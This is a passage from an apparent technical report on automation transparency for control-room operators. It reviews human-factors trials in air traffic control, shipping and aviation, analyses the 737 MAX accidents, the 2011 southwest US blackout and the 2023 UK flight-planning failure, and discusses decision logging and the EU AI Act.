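
- a personal model, which imitated that controller's own solutions
- a group model, trained on the solutions of many controllers
- an optimised model, which ignored their preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

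The display also had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only an arrow for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The highest added a written explanation, including how far apart the advice aimed to keep the aircraft at their closest point. Every controller worked with all nine combinations in two traffic situations. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice outright.

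| Site and situation | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Average change controllers made to the advised separation (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, B | No overall favourite | No reliable difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Largest for optimised |

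Controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged in Italian situation A but often altered it in Sweden. Both models were labelled "optimised", but their advice was quite different. The Italian model recommended a turn of about 15 degrees after 20 seconds and aimed for roughly 7 nautical miles of separation. The Swedish model waited more than a minute and a half and aimed for more than 10 nautical miles.

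Conformance affected workload in only one of the four cases, Italian situation B, where workload tended to be higher the less the advice conformed. In Swedish situation A, controllers responded faster to personal advice than to group advice. The changes in separation measure how far controllers departed from the advice, so they don't show whose solution was safer.

The personal advice did not always closely resemble the controller's own solutions. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so they based each personal model on patterns in six solutions per situation. Where there was a clear favourite, controllers also tended to rate that advice as closer to what they would have done. Acceptance therefore depended more on how similar the advice seemed to controllers than on how the researchers had labelled it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because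 controllers gave the ratings just after responding to the advice, and someone who likes a piece of advice may say that they would have done the same.

Transparency had no overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to become less favourable as it increased. But the effect differed between two groups of controllers, which Westin and colleagues divided by how close the controllers' usual separation was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. As transparency increased, the closer group's responses stayed the same or improved, while the other group's generally became less favourable. In Italian situation B, with the written explanation, the typical controller in the closer group kept the advised separation, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

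The explanation seems to have helped controllers see whether the advice suited them, which is useful even if they accept less of it. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's project summary on CORDIS, similarly says that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice. The trials could not test this because the researchers did not deliberately include bad advice. They also repeated each situation nine times, so by the later runs controllers may have known the problem too well to need an explanation.

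### Familiar advice that is wrong

If resemblance to users' own choices matters more than explanation, a high acceptance rate may show only that a tool recommends what they would have done anyway. Such a tool could save time but would add little to their judgement. Utilities usually buy an optimiser to find solutions their staff would miss, and staff are most likely to resist those solutions.

Experiments on ship steering show that this resistance can reduce safety. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an earlier study in which students used an aid that was right 87% of the time to avoid an approaching ship. The standard rule was to pass behind the other ship, which meant turning right. Students followed the aid 89% of the time when it recommended a right turn, but only 63% of the time when it recommended breaking the rule by turning left. When they rejected a left turn and kept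 to the rule, the ships passed much closer together.

The opposite error is accepting incorrect advice that is familiar. Those percentages cover correct and incorrect advice together, but if they held for incorrect advice alone, students would accept 89% of incorrect advice to turn right and 63% of incorrect advice to turn left. Making a tool's advice look more familiar would then lead people to accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its good advice.

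A model trained on one operator's decisions may also learn to overlook what that person overlooks. If an operator habitually forgets that a certain transformer overheats in the afternoon, the model could recommend the same mistake, and the operator would be unlikely to notice. A colleague with different habits might catch it, which is one reason to be wary of giving every operator a personal model.

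The effect of familiar advice can also be mistaken for the effect of an explanation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a newer experiment in which 72 students followed the aid more often, and steered more safely, than those in the earlier study. The researchers had told the students in advance that the aid considered safety, efficiency and the steering rules, but had also changed the aid to favour turns that followed the rules. The students may have responded to the explanation, the more familiar advice, or both.

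Personalised advice can also influence how people approach the problem. CORDIS points out that MAHALO's advice always solved a conflict with one instruction to one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. Once the advice is on the screen, controllers judge their own solutions against it, and this comparison can add work even when the advice is good.

### What controllers wanted from TAPAS

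*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes TAPAS, another European project, that studied when explanations should appear. Spanish air traffic staff tried two tools, each over three days. One helped planners balance traffic against capacity a day ahead, and the other helped controllers separate aircraft that could come into conflict within ten minutes.

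The planning tool proposed delays and altitude limits that would relieve all the overloaded parts of the airspace together. The software explained the proposals with a decision tree that imitated the trained model. Planners thought the explanations were appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They did not need to see each step the algorithm took to reach its solution, though they thought this would probably be useful for training and certification.

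The air traffic controllers were more interested in the consequences of the measures, such as the effect on each sector, the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They also liked being able to trace a total back to individual flights. One problem was that they had to accept all the measures or none. A grid plan with several switching actions could present the same problem, so an engineer would need to know which actions depend on each other and which they can safely leave out.

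The researchers designed the short-term tool to show the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, how close the aircraft would come, and a ranked list of instructions, without the model's reasoning. Most controllers said more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding. They preferred to see one solution, with others available on request, and wanted to know when the aircraft should return to its planned route. The tool was first on a separate screen, but controllers did not want to look away from the traffic and found it very useful once the researchers moved it onto the radar display.

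Controllers who disagreed with a solution still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. This can be reasonable when several solutions are safe. But the controllers also said that solutions should account for basic facts such as the highest altitude an aircraft can reach. A display that shows only that the conflict disappears could make an impractical instruction look acceptable.

Valle and colleagues recommend detailed explanations for training and less detail during operations, when people may not have time to read more. For short-term control, they prioritise reliable solutions over explanations and advise showing the effect of an action before the controller decides. They note that planners already trust an algorithm that allocates delays, even though it comes with no explanation, because it works. The evidence comes from questionnaires, observation and discussions, so it shows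 what staff wanted but not which display led to the best decisions.

The researchers also made the short-term tool malfunction while it was carrying out actions itself. Controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained controllers who still did the job by hand. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would weaken the skill they had just used.

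### A plain solution, a heat map and a storyboard

Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared forms of explanation directly. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 21 participants. The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section gives 11 experts and 10 students, which matches the preferences reported later. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were near the end of their training.

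All three displays showed a solution from a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best and varies them to find better ones.

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Plain solution | New flight paths, the instructions to give and their order, and the closest distance between aircraft |
| Heat map | The solution, with safe areas in green and conflicting paths in red, taken from the algorithm's search |
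| Storyboard | The solution as a sequence of steps, with an alternative and the last safe solution if the controller delayed |

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, then studied a display for up to a minute. They drew the solution they would use and answered questions about the display.

The explanations did not make people feel they understood the solution better. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated their understanding of how the tool had produced the solution at 4.0 with the plain solution, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. Students gave 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. On a combined measure of understanding, the plain solution scored reliably higher than the storyboard. Participants as a whole also found the plain solution more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard.

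All 11 experts said afterwards that they preferred the plain solution. Among the students, six preferred it, three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Experts said the plain solution was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Students liked the heat map's colours and the freedom to work out their own solution, but some participants said the map could hide important information on the radar.

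Brain recordings gave somewhat different results. A measure that the researchers associate with acceptance was highest for the storyboard among experts and for the heat map among students. These differences were not statistically reliable, so they are a poor reason to overrule what the experts said.

Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume theirs was better. Students trusted the advice more and were more likely to doubt themselves when it differed from their own solution. New operators may therefore need more protection against bad advice, even if they are more enthusiastic about the tool.

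Hurter and colleagues recommend omitting explanations when people must decide very quickly, and using them in training, system development and reviews after the event. This agrees with TAPAS, but their trial is limited evidence about quick decisions. Participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, had no other traffic to manage, and had little experience with the new displays. The researchers also did not test whether the heat map or storyboard helped people catch a bad solution.

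The storyboard's last safe solution is worth reconsidering despite the low ratings. A control room could display it as a single line, such as "This action works if you start it before 14:20," which would give an operator the deadline without the rest of the storyboard.

Designers can also try to make the automated controller itself easier to follow, so that it needs less explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Agent Mallard, a system designed to be interpretable. So far, Agent Mallard has had only preliminary expert reviews and initial tests.

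### Navigators supervising automatic collision avoidance

Ship navigators benefited more from seeing a system's reasoning. In an experiment reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 navigators interpreted the plans of a system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

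Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, explain how they designed the information in layers on a radar screen:

1. **Decision and plan.** The display shows the ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, its next turn and speed, and whether it will give way.
2. **Reasoning.** It highlights the ship on a collision course and any other ship that affects the plan, and marks where the navigator's own ship can safely turn.
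3. **Input data.** It identifies every ship the system has detected and shows the condition of the sensors.

The explanations began with the decision because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid a collision. The reasons and data came afterwards, for anyone who needed more detail. This order would suit a control room too, since an operator could stop reading once they had enough information to act.

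Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decision and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic made performance worse on all the main measures, except that transparency cancelled the effect of traffic on how well navigators understood the system's reasoning.

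Some of the gain in awareness is unsurprising, because a display that shows the system's reasoning makes questions about that reasoning easier to answer. The experiment is still useful evidence that professionals can take in this information without finding the task harder. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, treats transparency as an important prerequisite for safe supervision, but the 2024 article advises developers to be careful when using transparency in time-critical applications.

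The traffic situations were realistic but limited. A navigator created them in a desktop simulator, and other navigators reviewed them. The ship was in direct conflict with only one other ship at a time, and there was no bad weather or equipment failure. Participants only had to understand the plan, not take over from it, so the trial can't show whether they would have noticed a dangerous plan in time to change it.

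### Army aviators doing four tasks at once

In the US Army study *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) concluded that transparency had the opposite effect on workload. They used a desktop program to test 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to respond to warning lights, follow radio instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at once. Automation could take over any of the four tasks when a computer model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high.

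The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would take over a task or give it back. The panel also let the aviator adjust some of these decisions. Without it, aviators saw only the switches for the automation. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested each change of control or made it without the aviator's approval. Each aviator did a ten-minute session under each of the four conditions.

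| Average | No panel, automatic change | No panel, suggested change | Panel, automatic change | Panel, suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

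Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and concluded that the panel increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and made people worse at predicting what would happen next. They recommend hiding such information by default in demanding phases of flight. But the averages they report don't fit these conclusions well. Self-rated workload hardly differed, efficiency and prediction were better with the panel, and only understanding of the current situation was worse.

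The conflict may come from how the researchers combined the measures. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many measures into a few scores, and the plus or minus sign of each score is arbitrary. An analyst who doesn't check the scores against the original data can therefore report an effect in the wrong direction. Whatever the cause, this study is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

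The finding on changes of control is more consistent. Aviators understood the situation better when the automation suggested a change and let them decide, with or without the panel. They also spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as greater trust.

Even if the panel did increase workload, it was very different from the navigators' display. It showed when the automation would take over, but not why an action was right. Aviators also had to read it while handling four other tasks, whereas the navigators only had to interpret the situation in front of them. A control-room equivalent of the Army panel would display the software's estimate of the operator's workload and when it will start handling alarms. The nuclear trials by Skraaning and Jamieson also found no benefit from separate displays of what procedure automation was doing.

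### What should carry over to a utility control room

The trials differ in what people had to do and whether the automation ever let them down.

| Trial | What people did | Faults in the automation |
|---|---|---|
| MAHALO | Accepted or changed one turn per run | None added deliberately |
| TAPAS, short-term tool | Managed one sector at three levels of automation | Malfunctions in some runs |
| ARTIMATION | Drew a solution after seeing the tool's | None added deliberately |
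| Navigators | Interpreted a system's plan | No technical failures |
| Army aviators | Shared four simultaneous tasks with automation | Performed tasks at about 80–85% |

TAPAS tested whether people noticed malfunctions, but not whether a fuller display helped them do so. The Army automation made mistakes, but the panel explained only its timing. These trials therefore can't show whether explanations help professionals reject wrong advice.

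The tendency to compare advice with one's own solution should carry over to grid operators, because it comes more from expertise than from anything particular to aircraft. The grid operator who tested ACAT also objected that it tended to cut off customers when normal practice offered other options. A utility could let operators set a few preferences, as Westin and colleagues suggest for separation distance, and let the tool optimise the rest. In the earlier power-line example, moving 100 MW between generators left the line at 490 MW, just below its 500 MW limit. An operator who prefers a 5% margin would need to move 130 MW to bring the line down to 475 MW. If the tool shows its margin and lets the operator change it, the operator can get the preferred margin without rejecting the whole plan. The utility would still need to fix a minimum margin so that nobody could set an unsafe one.

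Utility operators will probably also want to see what an action would do. Planners and controllers in TAPAS both valued this information about proposed solutions, and operators need it to check an action in a simulator. Operators may also need extra time to read explanations, as the navigators did, although the size of the delay will depend on the display and the plant. Laboratory evidence on time limits gives no reason to think that a fuller display will offset the effects of time pressure.

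The finding that air traffic controllers need little explanation is much less likely to apply to grid and chemical plant operators. On a radar screen, a controller can see two aircraft converging and judge whether a turn will separate them. A grid diagram shows how equipment connects, but opening one switch can change the flow on many distant lines, and an operator can't work out all of those changes from the diagram. A chemical plant has similar hidden effects, some of which take hours to appear. Operators of both need to be given predicted values and times, which a controller can partly read from the radar screen.

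The heat map and MAHALO's diagram also work only when there are few variables to plot, such as heading and speed. An engineer could draw a safe region for the pressure and temperature of one reactor, but not for a grid with hundreds of adjustable generators and switches. For the grid, a table of the few power lines closest to their limits would probably be more useful.

An air traffic controller who dislikes the advice can often give a different instruction straight away and correct it a minute later. But a plant operator may need 20 minutes to start a generator or cool a vessel, so rejecting good advice can leave too little time for any other action to work. Suggesting an action and waiting for consent, which worked well in the aviation trials, is therefore safe in a plant only if the display also shows how long the operator can wait.

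## Accident investigations where people lacked an explanation

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* points out that research on transparency has lacked accounts of how real crews fared with automation. Official accident investigations supply some of these accounts. Investigators start from a real loss and work backwards to what people knew at the time, whereas researchers in a simulator trial choose the fault and know what the screen will show.

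People in the three cases below lacked different kinds of explanation. The messages in the table are invented.

| What people lacked | Clearest case | A message that would have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that automation had acted | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | "Automatic trim is pushing the nose down." |
| A reason for the action | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | "Left sensor shows the nose too high. Right sensor does not." |
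| A forecast of the next action | Arizona and Southern California blackout, 2011 | "San Diego will disconnect from the north above 8,000 amps. Now 7,200." |
| An explanation that someone other than the maker could read | UK flight planning, 2023 | "One flight plan leaves UK airspace before it enters. It is blocking the queue." |

All three systems ran on fixed logic that somebody could have read in advance. The people on duty either did not know that logic or did not learn it in time.

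### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too far after take-off and risk a stall. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acts during manual flight when a sensor shows the nose too high. In both accidents that sensor was faulty.

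Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Its crew reported a "flight control problem" to air traffic control shortly before contact was lost (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*).

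The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose dropping and see the trim wheels turning, but those wheels also turn in normal flight. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, the software pushing the nose down, and had also set off a stall warning and made the speed and height readings disagree. MCAS did not appear on any display, in the crew manual or in the training for pilots moving to the new model. When the pilots corrected the trim, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds later. They needed to know that software was moving the stabiliser because of one false reading, and that it would continue until they cut off the electric trim.

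Skraaning and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice to make automation invisible, one of two opposite meanings of "transparency". Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but the light would not have told them when MCAS had acted. After coming to regard MCAS as part of the speed trim system, Boeing merged this light with that system's failure light.

That classification also affected what Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Boeing presented it as an addition to speed trim and emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material. The FAA agreed. Skraaning and colleagues warn nuclear regulators that invisible automation may appeal to designers who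 care more about what a system does than whether operators understand it.

The best evidence on whether an explanation would have saved the Lion Air aircraft comes from the day before the crash, when another crew flew it with the same fault. They did not know about MCAS either, but they cut off the electric trim, moved the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. So pilots could survive the fault without an explanation if they found the right action. But the first crew's log entry left out important symptoms, and the next crew did not find that action. A message naming the cause and the switch for the electric trim would probably have helped the second crew.

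The case that the crew lacked an explanation is weaker for flight 302, because Boeing had told pilots about MCAS by then. The crew cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. To help them, an explanation would have had to come earlier, along with a warning to control their speed.

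Investigators also named other causes. The official Indonesian report on flight 610, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors, which Karmini and Mason (2019) summarise in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS activation as the only probable cause of the second crash, according to Flightradar24. US and French investigators then took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. According to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, they complained that the Ethiopian report had omitted their comments on human factors.

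Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe in the background if, among other changes, it had acted only when several sensors agreed. This check would have dealt with the false reading before any pilot needed to understand it.

### The Arizona and Southern California blackout

On 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California lost power within 11 minutes of one 500 kV transmission line going out of service. A grid should survive the loss of any single line, and FERC and NERC (2012) investigated why this one did not. FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

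The lost line had carried power west from Arizona to San Diego. Much of that power shifted to five lines entering San Diego from the north, and the rest flowed through smaller networks in between. The right-hand column shows the combined current on the five northern lines.

| Time | What happened | Amps |
|---|---|---|
| About 14:43 | Software at the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in southeastern California, shows that losing one of two transformers at Coachella Valley would overload the other past its trip point | |
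| 15:27:39 | The 500 kV line disconnects after a technician skips a step while isolating equipment | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Relays disconnect both Coachella Valley transformers within a second of each other | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | A relay disconnects a third IID transformer, at Ramon | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers disconnect around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line in IID's network disconnects | 8,400 |
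| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme shuts down 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects the line between IID and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | A separation scheme disconnects San Diego from the north | 0 |
| 15:38:38 | San Diego, Baja California and Yuma are all without power | 0 |

The separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station was set to act if the current stayed above 8,000 amps. It had never operated before. Its owner, Southern California Edison, had classed it as a "safety net" and believed this exempted the company from studying the scheme's effects. On the day of the accident, no organisation was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit.

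Operators were focused on other problems. California's grid operator saw that the flow on the northern lines was above their ordinary limit of 2,500 MW, and believed it had 30 minutes to reduce it. It called up generators, some of which took 20 minutes to start. The coordinator for the whole western grid was waiting for the 500 kV line to return, because the line's owner had said this would take minutes. The owner did not know that the two ends of the line were too far out of step to reconnect safely.

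IID's operators saw the flow on their line to San Diego reverse but did not know why, because they could not see that the 500 kV line was out of service. Within three seconds, the readings for the overloaded transformers had also gone off the scale.

A forecast would have been useful only briefly. The current took just over ten minutes to pass 8,000 amps, and the scheme acted 26 seconds later. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut off about 240 MW of customer load in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. FERC and NERC concluded that procedures and training based on the 8,000-amp limit might have prevented the separation if operators had acted earlier.

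Cutting 240 MW would probably not have been enough. The limit of 8,000 amps corresponds to about 3,100 MW, so this cut would have removed roughly 620 amps. The current was 8,700 amps before the scheme acted, so about 8,080 would have remained, slightly above the limit. The utility would have needed to cut at least 270 MW. This rough estimate ignores changes in voltage, but it suggests that an operator who saw the limit at 15:32 could have prevented the San Diego blackout by acting within a few minutes. The operator would have had to cut power to tens of thousands of customers to prevent a kind of failure that had never happened before.

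IID had a better opportunity 44 minutes before the line failed, when it could have reduced the load on the transformers. Its software had already produced the warning, but operators did not keep the results on screen and the alarms made no sound. IID instead planned to start turbines after both transformers had failed. The turbines needed about ten minutes, but the Ramon transformer lasted only four. It lasted that long because IID had mistakenly set its relay to trip at 207% of the normal rating instead of 120%. At the intended setting, the transformer would have disconnected almost at once.

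Grid organisations did not always share what they knew with each other. The Western Area Power Administration, a neighbouring grid operator, had lost the software that checks for dangerous failures and had not told the regional coordinator. The coordinator's software showed problems in that area, but its staff did not know that the Administration couldn't see them. The information could also be wrong. Two computer models of the western grid used values for the Coachella Valley transformers that differed by a factor of two, which changed the transformers' calculated loading by about 16%.

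FERC and NERC mainly blamed poor planning and operators' limited view of conditions beyond their own networks, but the automation's settings also mattered. The Coachella Valley relays acted at 127% of the normal rating, and the loss of the line pushed the load to 130%. A standard setting of at least 150% might have given operators time to respond. The scheme that shut down generation in Mexico was meant to protect a transformer that was carrying only 38% of its normal rating. The inquiry's simulation showed that the current would have settled at about 7,730 amps if the scheme had disconnected only the line and left the generators running, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. Correcting this setting would have been more reliable than explaining it to an operator with seconds to respond.

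### The UK flight-planning failure

The 2023 failure was slower, and the automation failed safely. On 28 August, software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down, disrupting the journeys of more than 700,000 people, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel, puts the likely cost at £75 million to £100 million.

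One valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure. The software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan and selected one with the code DVL. In the expanded route, DVL meant Deauville in France, but in the original plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave the UK long before it arrived. The software treated this as a critical error and shut down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down.

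| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | The plan arrives, and both systems shut down within about 20 seconds |
| 08:59 | The engineer on site tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | The engineer contacts a system expert on call at home |
| 11:00 | Restrictions on flights begin |
| 11:47 | The system expert arrives on site |
| 11:53 | The team contacts a design expert |
| 12:32 | Stored flight data runs out |
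| 12:39 | The team calls the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the flight plan |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The engineers could see that the system had stopped, but even the design expert did not recognise the fault message in its log and needed the manufacturer to interpret it. Restarting the software did not help, because a separate messaging system kept the flight plan that had caused the error at the front of its queue and resent it each time the two systems reconnected. The engineers needed to know which plan it was, that it was still in the queue, and how to move it.

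Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but the air traffic company, NATS, told the panel that it would have needed to restrict flights after about two hours however much data it had stored. Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times, and airborne flights kept changing. An alarm showing only "four hours of data left" would have been accurate, but it would have misled engineers about how much time they had.

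A readable message would probably have shortened this failure by hours. The software had detected that the exit came before the entry, so it had the information to describe the error plainly. But that description would not have been enough, because the engineers also had to understand how the queue in the other system worked. The panel found that the connections between systems were not clearly documented.

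Calling the manufacturer earlier might have helped almost as much. Automatic processing resumed 108 minutes after the team called. If they had called at 09:06 and work had then gone at the same pace, processing would have resumed at 10:54, just before the restrictions began. This timing is optimistic, because the engineers' earlier work had helped the manufacturer rule out several causes. Still, the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within half an hour of being contacted.

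The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel names several other causes of the delay. The system expert was at home on a public holiday and took an hour and a half to reach the site. The team followed its usual order for seeking help, and no one person was in charge of the whole incident. The panel also thought the system should have been designed to set aside the problem flight plan and continue with the rest. NATS replied that stopping was the safest choice because the software could not distinguish one faulty plan from many.

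The manufacturer's programmers had also missed the logic needed to handle duplicate codes, although NATS's specification had covered them. In July 2024, NATS reported that the original 2018 software had contained another check, which would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and kept the system running. The manufacturer left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. NATS had not known that the check existed, so it could not have noticed the omission.

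### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Once investigators know how an accident ended, they know which figure mattered. The blackout inquiry took eight months and drew on about 500 data requests, according to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*. On the day, more than 100 notable events happened in 11 minutes. Each of the regional coordinator's two offices had one operator to watch real-time conditions and another to study possible failures, and both operators were also answering telephone calls. They would have had to notice a warning about 8,000 amps amid these events and calls.

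In hindsight, waiting also looks less reasonable than it was. The 500 kV line had disconnected several times before, most recently that July, without causing a blackout. The value of IID's early warning also depends on how often the software gave such warnings, because an operator who sees one every hot afternoon will treat it differently from one who sees it twice a year.

Another problem is that accidents selected because people lacked an explanation will all show a missing explanation. Even accidents chosen at random could mislead. Suppose that operators lack some useful explanation in 80% of all disturbances, including those that end well. Three randomly chosen accidents would then all show a missing explanation about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), even if it had nothing to do with the outcome. The UK software had processed more than 15 million flight plans successfully, but nobody investigated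 whether engineers understood it while it was working.

Accidents in which people lacked an explanation cannot show the harm that explanations can do, such as how many pilots a message would have distracted each time MCAS worked correctly, or how many operators would have cut off customers needlessly because a display showed the current approaching a limit.

Comparisons make the evidence stronger. The Lion Air flight that landed safely is valuable because the aircraft and fault were the same. The blackout inquiry's simulations are also better evidence than a narrative, because investigators first reproduced the measured power flows and then changed one thing at a time. But they changed generators, relays and protection schemes, not what operators knew. A utility could test the effect of that knowledge by replaying the 2011 sequence in a training simulator and showing the 8,000-amp limit to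 half of the crews. It would also need runs in which the current rises to 7,500 amps and falls again by itself, to count how often crews cut power to customers unnecessarily.

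## What regulators require and what they can reconstruct

Investigators could reconstruct the 2011 blackout because equipment across the western grid had recorded currents and voltages as they changed. If a trained model had recommended some of that day's switching, these recordings would have shown which lines disconnected, but not the model's inputs, the other actions it compared, or what the operators saw on their screens. A utility has that information only if it decided in advance to keep it.

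### Approving a system and judging a decision

A regulator who has to approve a controller needs to know how it will behave in thousands of situations that haven't happened yet, and an explanation of a single action does little to show this. The regulator needs test results under many conditions, the limits beyond which the controller becomes unreliable, and trials that show how often operators catch its mistakes.

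Even extensive testing is weak evidence about rare errors. A controller that was wrong 1% of the time would make 300 sound recommendations in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so a regulator who sees such a run can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test cases without an error, and those cases would have to resemble the emergencies the utility will actually face. Some errors will appear only in service, and someone will have to work out afterwards what went wrong.

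Judging a past decision is a narrower task, and the regulator may have months for it. The fault could lie in the data, the model, the display or the operator's response. A reason such as "G2 is the cheapest unit available" may be enough for an operator with four minutes left, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the price was up to date, whether the controller compared G2 with anything else, or whether the operator had time to read the message. The reason may also misstate what drove the choice. With the original inputs and the same version of the software, the investigator can rerun the decision, changing one input at a time to see which ones affect it.

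### The record one decision should leave

For the overloaded power line used as an example earlier, a record could look like this. The entries are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Line at 540 MW, measured at 14:02:05. G2's spare capacity last updated at 13:30 | Whether the controller used old or faulty data |
| Versions | Controller 4.2, grid model of 1 March, margin set to 10 MW | Whether the same software gives the same answer again |
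| Options rejected | G1 to G2, 80 MW: no margin. G1 to G3, 250 MW: still 15 MW over | Whether a better action was available |
| Recommendation | Move 100 MW from G1 to G2. Line should fall to 490 MW. Start by 14:10 | What the controller predicted |
| Screen | Action and predicted flow visible. Age of G2's data not visible | What the operator could have known |
| Human response | Shown at 14:02:10, simulator opened at 14:02:40, accepted at 14:04:15 | Whether the operator had time to check, and did |
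| Result | G2 supplied only 60 MW. Line at 510 MW | Which prediction failed |

An investigator could see from these entries that G2's capacity was lower than the figure the controller used, that this figure was half an hour old, and that the operator ran a check but had no indication of its age. If the simulator used the same figure, the check could not have exposed the error. A log with only the recommendation and the word "accepted" would make the error look like the operator's mistake.

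Some controllers' decisions are harder to reproduce than others. An optimiser that searches at random may need the same random seed to reach the same plan. If a model keeps learning in service, the utility has to save each version that made decisions. A language-model assistant may word its answer differently each time, so the utility has to record the exact text the operator saw.

Most current logs cover the software better than the people. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody carried out. This fits the cases described earlier. During the 2011 blackout, no organisation was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit, which no single program's log would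 have revealed.

Storing the data is probably easier than collecting it from different suppliers' systems, keeping those systems' clocks in agreement and preserving old software in a form that still runs. A snapshot of 100,000 measurements at 16 bytes each takes 1.6 MB. Saving one every five minutes would take about 168 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Even a full record won't show what the operator was thinking. A utility could ask operators for a one-line reason when they reject a recommendation, but in an emergency it should let them write it afterward, because a compulsory text box would take up time they need to run the plant.

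### Logging, instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on these matters. It divides its main duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems, between the provider (usually the supplier) and the deployer (here the utility).

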